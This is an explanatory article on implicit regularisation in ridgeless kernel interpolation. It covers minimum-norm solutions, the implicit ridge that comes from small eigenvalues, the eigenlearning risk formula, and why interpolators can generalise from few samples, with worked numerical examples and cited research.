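# Implicit regularisation in ridgeless interpolation, and why interpolators can generalise from few samples

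## What does it mean to interpolate without a ridge?

Ridgeless interpolation is a method for learning a function from examples. Given a set of inputs and a number observed at each, it returns a function that fits every observation exactly. If many functions do, it returns the smallest, by a measure of size the user chooses beforehand. Experiments since the mid-2010s, and later theorems, have shown that this method can predict well even when the observations contain noise. Statisticians had long treated exact fitting as a mistake in that case.

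### Regression with noisy labels

The setting is regression, the task of predicting a number from an input. A learner receives n pairs (x_i, y_i), each an input with its label, drawn independently from one distribution. The input might be a list of measurements of a house, and the label its sale price. The usual model is

y_i = f*(x_i) + ξ_i,

where the target f* gives the average label at each input, and the noise ξ_i has mean zero and variance σ². The learner sees only the sum.

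The test error of a predictor f is its expected squared error on a fresh pair, and it splits into two parts:

E[(f(x) − y)²] = σ² + E[(f(x) − f*(x))²].

No predictor can have an expected squared error below σ² on new data. The training error is the average squared error on the n pairs already seen. An interpolator is a predictor with zero training error, so it reproduces the noise along with the signal. At a training input, its expected squared error against a fresh label is 2σ², twice the best possible, because the prediction and the new label contain independent noise. But when inputs vary continuously, a new input almost never coincides with a training input, so the error on new data depends on how the function behaves between the training inputs.

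### One observation, two weights

A simple example has one observation, x = (2, 1) with y = 5, and a predictor with two weights, w1·x1 + w2·x2. Any weights with 2w1 + w2 = 5 fit the observation exactly, including (2.5, 0), (0, 5), (1, 3) and (2, 1). Their predictions differ at most other inputs. At (1, −2), for example, they predict 2.5, −10, −5 and 0.

Every exact fit has the form (2, 1) + t(1, −2) for some number t. The two vectors are perpendicular, so the squared length of the weights is 5 + 5t². The shortest fit, called the minimum-norm interpolator, is therefore (2, 1), where t = 0. Epperly (2025), in *Make the Most of What You Have*, gives the same argument for any number of equations with more unknowns than equations, showing that the part of a solution in the span of the inputs fits the data by itself and the rest only adds length.

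Ridge regression reaches the same point by another road. It minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the size of the weights,

(2w1 + w2 − 5)² + δ(w1² + w2²),

where the number δ > 0 is the ridge. The solution is 5/(5+δ) times (2, 1). A ridge of 5 gives the weights (1, 0.5), which predict 2.5 at the training input instead of 5. A ridge of 1 gives a prediction of about 4.17 there, and a ridge of 0.01 gives the weights (1.996, 0.998). As δ goes to 0 the weights tend to (2, 1). Setting δ to exactly 0 would not single out any answer, since all the exact fits then tie; the limit does. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, use the word "ridgeless" in this sense, for the limit of ridge regression as the penalty vanishes.

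The example also illustrates bias and variance. If the inputs are held fixed and the noise is drawn repeatedly, bias is the error of the average prediction, and variance is the scatter of the predictions around that average. If the true weights are (1, 3), the observed label is 5 + ξ and the minimum-norm fit is (1 + ξ/5)(2, 1). The average fit is (2, 1), which differs from the true weights by (−1, 2), in the direction about which the single observation carries no information. This error is the bias, and it would remain even without noise. The ξ term produces the variance. A ridge of 5 halves the effect of the noise on the fit, so the variance falls to a quarter, but it also moves the average weights further from the truth, raising their squared distance from (1, 3) from 5 to 6.25. Choosing a ridge has traditionally meant trading bias against variance.

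Gradient descent, the standard way of training a model by small downhill steps on its error, finds the minimum-norm solution if the weights start at zero, even though the norm isn't part of the objective. Each step adds a multiple of x times the current error to the weights, so here every step moves along the direction (2, 1). With a step size of 0.1, the weights are 0.5, 0.75 and then 0.875 times (2, 1), and they converge to (2, 1). They always stay on that line, which meets the set of exact fits at only one point. Hastie and colleagues prove in a few lines that gradient descent on least squares converges to the minimum-norm solution when it starts from zero with a small enough step size. If it starts from (1, 0) instead, it ends at (2.2, 0.6), which also fits exactly but has a larger norm.

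### Kernels and the functions they allow

Straight-line rules are too rigid for most data, and kernels allow more flexible ones. A kernel k(x, x′) measures the similarity of two inputs. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/γ²), equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a scale set by the bandwidth γ. The similarities among the n training inputs form the n-by-n kernel matrix K. A similarity function is a kernel if it is symmetric and this matrix never has a negative eigenvalue, whatever the inputs.

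Each kernel brings its own space of functions, known as a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. As Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, set out the construction, one takes all weighted sums of the form f(x) = Σ c_i k(x, x_i), for any points x_i and any weights c_i, and adds their limits. The size of such a function, its norm, comes from

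‖f‖² = Σ_i Σ_j c_i c_j k(x_i, x_j).

For the common kernels, a large norm means a rough function. Epperly works through a kernel on the interval from 0 to 1 whose squared norm is the integral of f² plus the integral of the squared slope, so a steep or wiggly function has a large norm.

Kernel ridge regression looks through the whole space for the function that minimises

Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i)² + δ‖f‖².

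The space may have infinitely many dimensions, yet the answer takes only n numbers to write down. Split any candidate f into a weighted sum of the n functions k(·, x_i) and a remainder at right angles to all of them. The remainder is zero at every training input, so it leaves the errors alone and only adds to the norm; the best f has none. What is left is a linear system, with the solution

f(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + δI)⁻¹ Y,

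where k(x) lists the similarities between x and the training inputs, Y lists the labels and I is the identity matrix. This is the form in which Zhou, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression*, write it. Many other works average the errors instead of summing them and call the penalty λ; their λ is δ/n. (The two-weight example is the special case in which the kernel is the ordinary product x1x1′ + x2x2′. Then K is the single number 5, and the formula returns 5(2x1 + x2)/(5 + δ).)

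If K is invertible, the prediction tends to k(x)ᵀK⁻¹Y as δ goes to 0. At a training input, k(x)ᵀ is a row of K, so k(x)ᵀK⁻¹ is a row of the identity matrix and the prediction equals the label. Of all the functions in the space that fit every label exactly, this one has the smallest norm, so the ridgeless solution is also called the minimum-norm interpolator.

### Infinitely many features

A theorem that James Mercer published in 1909 turns all of this back into linear regression. For a continuous kernel on a closed and bounded set of inputs,

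k(x, x′) = Σ_i λ_i φ_i(x) φ_i(x′).

The functions φ_i are the modes of the kernel. Under the input distribution, each has mean square 1, and the product of any two different modes has mean 0. The numbers λ_1 ≥ λ_2 ≥ … > 0 are the kernel eigenvalues. If we take √λ_i φ_i(x) as the i-th feature of the input x, the kernel is the dot product of the feature lists of two inputs. A function in the space is then a linear rule with weights w_i on these features, and its norm is the length of the weight vector. Kernel ridge regression is ridge regression on these features, of which there may be infinitely many. The argument about gradient descent therefore applies here too, and gradient descent started from zero weights reaches the kernel's minimum-norm interpolator.

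Kanagawa and colleagues illustrate the expansion with a family of kernels for periodic functions on the interval from 0 to 1. The modes are a constant and the sines and cosines of the Fourier series. The two waves of frequency m have the eigenvalue m^(−2s), where the whole number s sets the smoothness. A function that includes mode i with coefficient a needs the weight a/√λ_i, which adds a²/λ_i to its squared norm. With s = 1, a wave of frequency 10 therefore adds a hundred times as much as a wave of frequency 1 with the same amplitude, and with s = 2 it adds ten thousand times as much. Preferring a small norm thus means preferring modes with large eigenvalues, and the preference is stronger when the eigenvalues fall faster. The eigenvalues depend on the input distribution as well as the kernel, so the same kernel has a different expansion when the inputs are distributed differently.

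Having more features than observations is a larger version of the two-weight case, with n equations and more than n unknowns. As long as K is invertible, the model can fit any labels exactly, including labels that are pure noise.

### Where exact fitting needs explaining

Suppose first that there is no noise, as when the labels come from a deterministic computer simulation. Then exact fitting is the natural thing to do, since a predictor that misses a training label is simply wrong at a point where the right answer is known. The theory is also kind to it. Epperly proves that if the target lies in the kernel's function space, the squared error of the minimum-norm interpolator at any input x is at most

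(k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀK⁻¹k(x)) · ‖f*‖².

The bracket depends on the training inputs but not on their labels. It is zero at the training inputs and cannot grow as more are added.

Label noise can greatly increase the norm of an interpolating function when inputs are close together. Suppose two inputs each have similarity 1 with themselves and 0.99 with each other. If both labels are 1, the smallest function through them has a squared norm of about 1. If noise has made the labels 1 and −1, the function must change from 1 to −1 over a tiny distance, and its squared norm is 200. With a ridge of 0.1, the fitted function keeps about 95% of the labels' average but only 9% of their difference, which is desirable if the difference is mostly noise. The ridgeless solution fits both exactly.

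Textbooks therefore advise against fitting the training data exactly. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman wrote in their standard text of 2009 that a model with zero training error is overfit and "will typically generalize poorly", a sentence that *Fit without fear* (2021), a survey by Mikhail Belkin, quotes as typical of the received view. Classical learning theory supported this advice, since it guarantees that training error is a fair guide to test error if the class of functions has limited capacity. Capacity is roughly the ability to fit arbitrary samples, so the guarantee does not cover a class that can fit any labels.

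The textbook warning against interpolation is sometimes right. Epperly uses a Gaussian kernel to fit the ages of physics Nobel laureates against the year of the prize. With a ridge of 1, the fitted curve is fairly stable through the twentieth century and rises afterwards. With a ridge of 100 it is nearly flat, and with a ridge of 10⁻¹³ it oscillates wildly.

However, many interpolators do generalise well. *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (2018), by Belkin, Hsu and Mitra, points to interpolating methods that classify well even when a large share of the training labels is wrong. In *Just Interpolate*, Liang and Rakhlin (2018) found that kernel regression on images of handwritten digits did best with no ridge. The paper that made the word "ridgeless" familiar has the same first author as the textbook, Trevor Hastie. *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (2024)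 objects to the term "benign overfitting" because overfitting already implies harm. In *Deep learning*, Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) use "overfitting" literally, to mean fitting the data too closely, whether or not harm follows. Their usage is more convenient because it leaves open the question of harm, which still has to be investigated.

Good prediction can require nearly interpolating the data even when the labels contain a little noise. In *Memorize to Generalize*, Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi (2022) studied linear regression in which the number of features exceeds the number of samples by a fixed factor. They showed that as the noise variance σ² becomes small, any method whose training error stays above a constant times σ⁴ predicts worse than the best predictor. Since σ⁴ is then far smaller than σ², the best predictor's training error must be far below the noise variance.

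A small norm alone does not guarantee that an interpolator predicts well. The wild curve through the laureates' ages, for example, is the smallest-norm fit that its kernel allows, to within a ridge of 10⁻¹³. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue that classical theory does not justify expecting the minimum-norm interpolator to predict best because it is the simplest function that fits. The classical theorems concern the simplicity of a whole class of functions, whereas a small norm is a property of one function. This objection is only partly fair for kernel regression, where theorems do bound the test error of the minimum-norm interpolator, but those theorems need conditions on the eigenvalues, the noise and the target.

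## Where does the regularisation come from when the ridge is zero?

The regularisation comes from the kernel's small eigenvalues. Together they add almost the same number to every diagonal entry of the kernel matrix and very little to the other entries, so they act much like a ridge, which adds a constant to the diagonal. Splitting the kernel matrix into a part from the large eigenvalues and a part from the small ones shows this. An equation for the size of this implicit ridge then leads to a formula for the test error.

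For example, suppose a kernel has 10 modes with eigenvalue 1 and 10,000 modes with eigenvalue 0.0001, and there are n = 100 training inputs. Zhou and colleagues call a spectrum of this shape "junk features", where the junk is the many small modes.

### Splitting the kernel matrix

Each entry of K is a sum over modes, K_ij = Σ_m λ_m φ_m(x_i) φ_m(x_j). Splitting the sum after the tenth mode gives K = K_head + K_tail.

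A diagonal entry of K_tail is 0.0001 times a sum of 10,000 squares. Each square averages 1, so the entry is close to 1. An off-diagonal entry is 0.0001 times a sum of 10,000 products, which are positive about as often as negative and mostly cancel. If the modes behave like independent Gaussian variables, the diagonal entries typically differ from 1 by about 0.014, and the off-diagonal entries from 0 by about 0.01. There are 9,900 off-diagonal entries, so their combined effect is not nothing, but the eigenvalues of K_tail still lie between roughly 0.8 and 1.2. To a fair approximation, then,

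K ≈ K_head + I.

Ridge regression on the ten large modes alone, with a ridge of 1, inverts this same matrix. In the ridgeless case, the 1 is the sum of the 10,000 small eigenvalues, not a value someone chose.

Ridge regression with a ridge of 1 doesn't fit the training labels exactly, but the interpolator does, and the small modes account for the difference. Let c = K⁻¹Y, so that the interpolator's prediction at x is k_head(x)ᵀc + k_tail(x)ᵀc. The head piece is approximately the ridge fit, and the entries of c are approximately that fit's residuals (the labels minus the ridge predictions). At the training input x_j, the j-th entry of k_tail(x_j) is about 1 and the others are about 0.01 in size, so the tail piece adds back the j-th residual and the prediction equals the label. At a new input, all 100 entries are about 0.01 in size, with random signs. If the residuals are mostly noise, the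 tail piece is only about a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. The interpolator is thus a ridge fit with a narrow spike at each training input.

The same argument works for other kernels if the tail is long and flat enough. If S_k is the sum of all eigenvalues after the k-th, K_tail is close to S_k times the identity when S_k is much larger than nλ_{k+1}, where λ_{k+1} is the largest eigenvalue in the tail. In the example, S_10 is 1 and nλ_11 is 0.01. If instead each eigenvalue were half the one before, S_k would be only twice λ_{k+1} for every k, and no part of the kernel matrix would act as a ridge. The Gaussian kernel's eigenvalues also fall exponentially when the inputs lie on a line, which is consistent with its wild interpolating curve for the laureates' ages.

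Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression*, turned this picture into bounds for linear regression with inputs that rarely take extreme values. Let v_i be the target's coefficient on mode i, so that f* = Σ v_i φ_i. If the eigenvalues of K_tail + δI are all within a constant factor of one another, then up to constants

bias ≤ Σ_{i>k} v_i² + Σ_{i≤k} v_i² ((δ + S_k)/(nλ_i))²,

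variance ≤ σ² (k/n + n Σ_{i>k} λ_i² / (δ + S_k)²).

The explicit ridge δ appears only in the combination δ + S_k, so the tail sum S_k acts in the bounds like an added ridge penalty. The bias bound counts the part of the target in the tail entirely as error and adds a small shrinkage term for the rest. In the example, with δ = 0, the variance terms are 0.1σ² for the ten large modes and 0.01σ² for the 10,000 small ones. Tsigler and Bartlett also proved lower bounds of the same size under somewhat stronger assumptions, so under those assumptions the bounds from the head-tail split are tight up to constant factors.

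The effect of an explicit ridge depends on the tail. When S_k is far below nλ_{k+1} for every k, the analyst has to add a ridge of about nλ_{k+1} to keep the matrix well behaved. When S_k exceeds nλ_{k+1} by a large constant factor, a small positive ridge makes little difference. When it exceeds it by an enormous factor, even a negative ridge can help. In the example, δ = −0.5 would halve the penalty on the ten large modes, reducing their bias without much extra variance, which helps if the signal is strong relative to the noise.

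*Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) applies the same split to classification, again adding the explicit ridge to the tail sum. Its results suggest that harmless overfitting there also requires a few large directions followed by a long tail. For smooth kernels on high-dimensional data, *Kernel regression in high dimensions* (Liu, Liao and Suykens, 2021) uses an approximation in which the multiple of the identity depends on the curvature of the kernel function.

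### An equation for the hidden ridge

The split leaves open where to cut, and it handles modes of intermediate size badly. The equation for the implicit ridge κ deals with all the modes at once. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021) derive it in *The Eigenlearning Framework* with little more than linear algebra.

Start with noiseless labels and no ridge. Let φ_i now stand for the list of values that mode i takes at the n training inputs. If the target is exactly mode i, the fitted function contains mode i with the coefficient

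T_i = λ_i φ_iᵀ K⁻¹ φ_i.

This number lies between 0 and 1 and is the share of the mode that the interpolator recovers from this training set. Since K = Σ_i λ_i φ_i φ_iᵀ, the shares add up to the trace of K⁻¹K, which is exactly n for every kernel and every set of training inputs that makes K invertible. Simon and colleagues call this a conservation law. They illustrated it with a circle of ten points, where the ten shares added up to n exactly for kernel regression and approximately for wide neural networks.

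Next, separate mode i from the rest by writing K = K′ + λ_i φ_i φ_iᵀ. A standard identity for inverting a matrix after a change of this kind, the Sherman–Morrison formula, gives

T_i = λ_i/(λ_i + κ_i), where κ_i = 1/(φ_iᵀ K′⁻¹ φ_i).

This is still exact. The approximation comes now. Suppose that the entries of φ_i behave like n independent standard Gaussian draws that have nothing to do with K′. Then φ_iᵀK′⁻¹φ_i is close to the trace of K′⁻¹, and it hardly changes from one training set to another. Leaving out one mode among thousands also hardly changes it, so κ_i is nearly the same number κ for every mode. The average share of mode i, its learnability, is therefore

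L_i = λ_i/(λ_i + κ),

and since the shares must add up to n,

Σ_i λ_i/(λ_i + κ) = n.

To bring back an explicit ridge, Simon and colleagues run the head-and-tail argument in reverse. They add δ/M to each of M eigenvalues, where M is enormous, which has the same effect on the kernel matrix as adding δ to its diagonal. Each of these additions contributes about (δ/M)/κ to the sum, or δ/κ in total, so that

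Σ_i λ_i/(λ_i + κ) + δ/κ = n.

We can now see the link with the split matrix. For modes with eigenvalues far below κ, the fraction λ_i/(λ_i + κ) is almost λ_i/κ, so a tail of such modes whose eigenvalues sum to S contributes about S/κ, which is what an explicit ridge of S would contribute.

When δ = 0, κ stays positive if the kernel has more modes than there are samples. At κ = 0 every fraction equals 1, so the sum is the number of modes, which is more than n. As κ grows, the sum falls steadily towards 0, so it equals n at exactly one positive value of κ. If there are exactly n modes, κ is 0. If there are fewer, the model can't fit arbitrary labels.

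Simon and colleagues also give simple bounds on κ. Counting each of the first ℓ modes as at most 1, and every later one as at most λ_i/κ, gives κ ≤ (δ + S_ℓ)/(n − ℓ) for any ℓ below n. In the other direction, κ is at least λ_ℓ(ℓ/n − 1) for any ℓ from n up to the number of modes. For the example, taking ℓ = 10 in the upper bound and ℓ = 10,010 in the lower one puts κ between 0.0099 and 0.0111. The exact equation is

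10/(1 + κ) + 1/(0.0001 + κ) = 100,

and its solution is κ ≈ 0.0110. The ten large modes use up nearly 10 of the 100 units on the right-hand side. The small modes have to supply the remaining 90, which makes κ about 1/90. Dropping the small modes and adding an explicit ridge of 1 gives κ ≈ 0.0111, so the two descriptions agree to about 1%.

| | 10 large modes | 10,000 small modes |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue λ | 1 | 0.0001 |
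| Learnability L | 0.989 | 0.009 |
| Sum of L over the group | 9.9 | 90.1 |
| Share of squared coefficient missed on average, (1 − L)² | 0.0001 | 0.98 |

About nine-tenths of the interpolator's total learnability is in modes it barely learns. How well it learns a mode depends on how the mode's eigenvalue compares with κ. A mode with an eigenvalue ten times κ has a learnability of 0.91, one with an eigenvalue equal to κ has 0.5, and one with an eigenvalue a tenth of κ has 0.09.

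κ is a penalty per sample, comparable with the eigenvalues, while δ is comparable with nκ, which is 1.10 in the example. Jacot, Spadaro and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel Alignment Risk Estimator*, call κ the signal capture threshold, while Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, use κ to mean n times the quantity used here.

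### The risk formula

Once κ is known, so is the approximate test error, averaged over training sets. With no explicit ridge it is

test error ≈ E_0 · (Σ_i (1 − L_i)² v_i² + σ²), where E_0 = n/(n − Σ_i L_i²).

With an explicit ridge the formula has the same form, and only the value of κ changes.

The sum in the brackets measures the signal that the average fit misses. On average the fitted function contains mode i with coefficient L_i v_i instead of v_i, so it falls short by (1 − L_i)v_i, and the sum adds the squares of these shortfalls. The σ² is the variance of the noise in a fresh label. Simon and colleagues obtain this term by treating the noise as part of the target in a mode with eigenvalue 0. Such a mode has learnability 0, so all of its weight counts as error, as it does for any unlearnable signal.

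The factor E_0, the overfitting coefficient, accounts for the scatter of the fit around its average as both the training inputs and the noise vary. The coefficient on mode i has a variance of L_i²R/n, where R is the test error itself. R appears there because everything the fit gets wrong, whether noise or missed signal, disturbs the estimate of every coefficient. Adding up the variances gives

R = Σ_i (1 − L_i)² v_i² + σ² + R · Σ_i L_i²/n,

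and solving for R gives the formula. E_0 is close to 1 when the squares of the learnabilities add up to much less than n. That happens when many modes share the total thinly, and in the example E_0 is about 1.12. It becomes very large when about n modes have learnabilities near 1 and the rest have almost none.

Suppose the target lies entirely in the ten large modes, its squared coefficients add up to 1, and σ² = 0.25. The formula gives a test error of 0.28, against a best possible 0.25, even though the interpolator fits 100 noisy labels exactly. But if the target is a single small mode with coefficient 1 and there is no noise, the test error is 1.10, which is worse than the 1 from predicting 0 everywhere. The hidden ridge protects against noise by suppressing anything that looks like a small mode, even when the target depends on that mode.

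These expressions also agree with the bounds of Tsigler and Bartlett. For a large mode, 1 − L_i is close to κ/λ_i, and κ is roughly (δ + S_k)/n. Together, these approximations reproduce the shrinkage term in their bias bound. For the variance, their bounds give 0.1σ² and 0.01σ², while these expressions give 0.098 and 0.008 times the test error.

### What the formula assumes, and how well it does

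Jacot and colleagues, Canatar and colleagues, and Simon and colleagues all assume in some form that the features φ_i(x) can be replaced by independent Gaussian variables. This is literally false for nearly every kernel. For the periodic kernels of the previous section, the wave of frequency 1 completely determines the wave of frequency 2, and neither exceeds √2 in absolute value. The hope is that the test error depends only on the averages and correlations of the features, a property known as universality. Simon and colleagues say there is no satisfying explanation yet of why the assumption works so well, though they point to similar behaviour in random matrix theory, where the details of the entries often have little effect on the result.

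The formula is older than the interest in interpolation. According to Simon and colleagues, Peter Sollich derived an estimate of the same kind in 2001 for Gaussian process regression. In 2020 Jacot and colleagues made the Gaussian assumption explicit and proved approximations for the mean and variance of the fitted function. They describe their threshold as a translation of the effective ridge in *Implicit Regularization of Random Feature Models* (2020), on models that replace a kernel with a finite number of random features. That effective ridge is always larger than the explicit one and shrinks as the number of features per sample grows. However, the error terms in the theorems of Jacot and colleagues grow with the sum of the eigenvalues divided by δ, so the theorems give no guarantee as the ridge goes to 0.

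What Jacot and colleagues added for practice was a way to do without the eigenvalues. The threshold κ is close to 1 divided by the trace of (K + δI)⁻¹, which anyone can compute from the training inputs. The test error is then approximately

n · Yᵀ(K + δI)⁻²Y / (trace of (K + δI)⁻¹)².

The estimate of test error stays finite at δ = 0, where the training error is 0 and therefore uninformative. In tests on 2,000 images of handwritten 7s and 9s from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images, and on 1,000 examples from a data set about the Higgs boson, the estimate closely followed the true test error over a range of ridges and bandwidths.

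Canatar and colleagues derived the risk formula with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that averages over all possible training sets but isn't a proof. In tests on real images with a neural tangent kernel, which describes the training of a very wide neural network, the formula predicted the learning curves for telling 0s from 1s and 8s from 9s, including the faster fall in error for 0s and 1s. With a Gaussian kernel and a ridge of 0.01, it also matched experiments on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. They report that it describes the average error well even with a few samples, although the errors from individual training sets then scatter widely around the average.

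Simon and colleagues obtained the same formula in 2021 by the shorter route above and checked learnabilities as well as test errors. Their data were points on a circle, a hypercube and a sphere, and two-class subsets of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The predictions agreed with results from both the kernel method and trained networks with four hidden layers of width 500. They mention that Wei and colleagues found a similarly good match in 2022 for CIFAR-100, using kernels taken from residual networks.

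The formula used in all of these comparisons requires the eigenvalues and the target's coefficients, which is why Zhou and colleagues adopt the name "omniscient risk estimate" for it. For real images, researchers estimate these quantities from a large labelled sample, usually much larger than the training sets whose error they then predict. A good match shows that the formula describes kernel regression correctly, but someone with only 100 labels could not have made the same prediction this way. The version based on the kernel matrix is useful for that reason.

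Part of this has now been proved. Cheng and Montanari showed in 2022 that the formula's bias is accurate to a relative error of about 1/√n and its variance to about 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, even with infinitely many features. But they assumed that the target is very smooth and that the features are well concentrated. The second assumption excludes most non-linear kernels on a sphere. Misiakiewicz and Saeed (2024), in *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression*, removed both restrictions. They assume instead that the leading modes have controllable tails and that the rest of the kernel matrix concentrates around a fixed diagonal matrix. This is the same head-and-tail split, used as an assumption in a proof. They verified these conditions for kernels on the sphere that depend only on the inner product of the inputs.

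They also proved that the estimate computed from the kernel matrix, known as generalised cross-validation, is accurate over a range of ridges that includes 0. They set the ridge to exactly 0 in their experiments. On MNIST digits, with three kernels and up to 20,000 training images, the measured errors, averaged over 50 random training sets, were close to the predicted curves. This is the most direct evidence on real data that the formula holds for interpolators.

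Two 2026 papers extend the formula to new methods, both for a fixed positive ridge. Kamisoyama, Nagano and Terashi (2026), in *Double Descent in Quantum Kernel Ridge Regression*, derive it for kernels that a quantum circuit computes. Their proof needs features that vary smoothly with the inputs, which such circuits provide, and the formula agreed closely with simulated test errors for models with only 3 and 5 qubits. Takhanov and Assylbekov (2026), in *Conditional KRR*, show that kernel regression that leaves a chosen set of features unpenalised behaves like ordinary kernel ridge regression with a modified kernel, up to an extra error of order 1/√n, so existing risk estimates carry over. The constants in their bound grow without limit as the ridge shrinks, so it doesn't cover interpolators.

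### Bounds without Gaussian features

Barzilai and Shamir (2023), in *Generalization in Kernel Regression Under Realistic Assumptions*, are much more critical of the Gaussian assumption. Their counterexample is an ordinary case, a Gaussian kernel with normally distributed inputs on the real line. The third and higher moments of the kernel's modes grow without limit along the sequence, so the later modes are far from Gaussian. Something similar happens for kernels on a sphere in three dimensions.

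They assume much less, roughly that the total size of an input's features, in the head and in the tail, never differs from its average by more than a constant factor. Many common kernels satisfy this, including the neural tangent kernel and other kernels that depend only on the inner product of the inputs. Under this condition they prove bounds on the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix that amount to K ≈ K_head plus a constant times the identity. The constant acts like an explicit ridge, and they call this effect self-regularisation.

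Barzilai and Shamir show, for instance, that if λ_i is proportional to 1/(i log^{1+a} i) for some a > 0, the smallest eigenvalue of K/n is larger than λ_n by a factor of at least about log n, because all the modes after the n-th contribute to it.

From there they bound the bias and variance of kernel regression at any ridge, including 0. The bounds depend on how close K_tail is to a multiple of the identity, which they measure by roughly the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest. If the ratio stays bounded, they recover the bounds of Tsigler and Bartlett without requiring Gaussian or even light-tailed features. Because these are upper bounds up to unspecified constants, they can show that the variance shrinks at a certain rate but can't give a figure like the 0.28 of the example, which the risk formula can.

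The results of the two approaches can also differ by more than constants. When the eigenvalues fall as i^{−1−a}, as they do for many neural tangent kernels with fixed input dimension, the Gaussian assumption implies that the variance of the interpolator stays bounded as n grows. Without that assumption, Barzilai and Shamir can only show that the variance grows no faster than about n^{2a}, because the eigenvalues of K_tail may spread apart. This is only an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that the variance grows. But when they tested the kernel of a three-layer network on inputs spread evenly over a disk, with labels that were pure noise, the median variance over 100 trials appeared to keep rising with the number of samples.

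## How can an interpolator learn from few samples?

An interpolator can learn a target from few samples when most of the target lies in a few modes with large eigenvalues. The total number of modes matters much less. Both follow from the rule that, at zero ridge, the learnabilities of all modes sum to exactly n.

### One unit per sample

Each new sample adds exactly one unit of learnability, divided among the modes. Simon and colleagues differentiate the equation for κ and find that mode i's share is proportional to L_i(1 − L_i), so a mode gains most when its learnability is about a half, and little when it is close to 0 or 1.

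In the earlier kernel with ten modes of eigenvalue 1 and 10,000 of eigenvalue 0.0001, the ten large modes receive 91% of the first unit, because the division is at first proportional to the eigenvalues and those ten account for 10 of the total of 11. By n = 100 they are nearly full and receive about 0.1% of the next unit. The table gives the figures in between for a target that lies entirely in the ten large modes and has squared coefficients that add up to 1.

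| Samples n | Implicit ridge κ | Share of the target recovered | Test error, no noise | Test error, σ² = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.370 | 73% | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.092 | 92% | 0.012 | 0.44 |
| 50 | 0.025 | 98% | 0.0007 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.011 | 99% | 0.0001 | 0.28 |

Without noise, twenty samples are plenty for a model with 10,010 modes. With noise, the interpolator needs more, because the overfitting coefficient E_0 is 2.14 at ten samples and takes a hundred samples to fall to 1.12. As before, these results are averages over training sets.

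If all 10,010 modes instead have the same eigenvalue, they share the units evenly, so 100 samples recover 1% of each. The test error without noise is 0.99, barely below the error of 1 from predicting 0 everywhere. Recovering 90% of the same target would take about 9,000 samples.

Large eigenvalues on irrelevant modes also hurt recovery of the target. If 90 of the small modes also had an eigenvalue of 1, 50 samples would recover 49% of the target instead of 98%. Simon and colleagues prove that for any training set, raising one mode's eigenvalue never lowers the recovered share of that mode and never raises the share of another. A mode can also hold at most one unit, so no kernel can recover 90% of each of m modes from fewer than 0.9m samples.

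If the target is a single mode with a small eigenvalue, the first samples increase the test error. It is 1 with no data, 2.14 after ten samples, 1.72 after twenty and 1.10 after a hundred. With few samples, some combination of the large modes fits the labels nearly as well as the true mode does and has a much smaller norm, so the interpolator consists mostly of that combination. According to Simon and colleagues, at zero ridge the first samples increase the error for any mode whose eigenvalue is below Σλ_i²/(2Σλ_i), which is 0.45 here.

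They also use the rule to show that some simple functions can't be learned without a very large number of examples. Take strings of d bits, with d odd, and let the target be 1 or −1 according to whether the number of ones is odd or even. For a kernel that doesn't change when both inputs are rotated together, the modes are the parities of subsets of the bits. The parity of all d bits has the smallest eigenvalue among the 2^(d−1) subsets of odd size. Those modes share at most n units, and the parity of all d bits gets the smallest share, which is at most n/2^(d−1). The test error is therefore at least (1 − n/2^(d−1))². With 21 bits and 100,000 examples, this lower bound is 0.82.

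### Measuring the match between kernel and target

Canatar and colleagues measure how well a kernel suits a target by the share of the target's power that lies in the first k modes:

C(k) = (v_1² + … + v_k²) / Σ_i v_i².

They call this match task-model alignment. For the target in the table, C(10) is 1. If it were 0.9, with the other tenth of the power in the small modes, the noise-free error at n = 100 would be 0.11 instead of 0.0001. They use the risk formula to show that, for two noise-free targets with the same kernel and inputs, the one with the higher C at every k has the lower error relative to its total power at every sample size. C alone can't rank two kernels on the same target, because their eigenvalues also differ.

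To compute C for real images, Canatar and colleagues treat the whole collection as the input distribution, diagonalise its kernel matrix, and write the labels as a combination of the eigenvectors. In their digit experiment, the kernel's eigenvalues were almost the same for 0s and 1s as for 8s and 9s, so they can't explain the faster learning of the first pair. But C rose faster for 0s and 1s, and a plot of the images along the top two modes separated 0s from 1s much more clearly than 8s from 9s. With a Gaussian kernel, MNIST and CIFAR-10 also had similar eigenvalues but very different C. The ranking result doesn't strictly cover these comparisons, because the images differ as well as the labels, but the full risk formula does.

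Among the four two-class image tasks that Simon and colleagues tested, those with higher learnability had more of their power in the top modes. On their synthetic data, the learnabilities at n = 8 and n = 64 fell on a single S-shaped curve once they divided each eigenvalue by κ. (The curve is the one that gives the chance that a particle occupies an energy level in a free Fermi gas, a standard model in physics in which each level holds at most one particle.)

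### A staircase of sample sizes

If rotation leaves a kernel unchanged and the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, the modes are polynomials, and those of the same degree form a block with the same eigenvalue. There are d modes of degree 1, about d²/2 of degree 2 and, in general, about d^l/l! of degree l. The eigenvalue of degree l is of order d^(−l), so the eigenvalues in each block add up to roughly a constant, whatever the dimension.

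This makes the learning curve a staircase. The blocks that the model has not yet learned act as the hidden ridge, and since their eigenvalues add up to a constant, κ is of order 1/n. A mode of degree l is well learned once its eigenvalue d^(−l) is much larger than κ, so n must be much larger than d^l.

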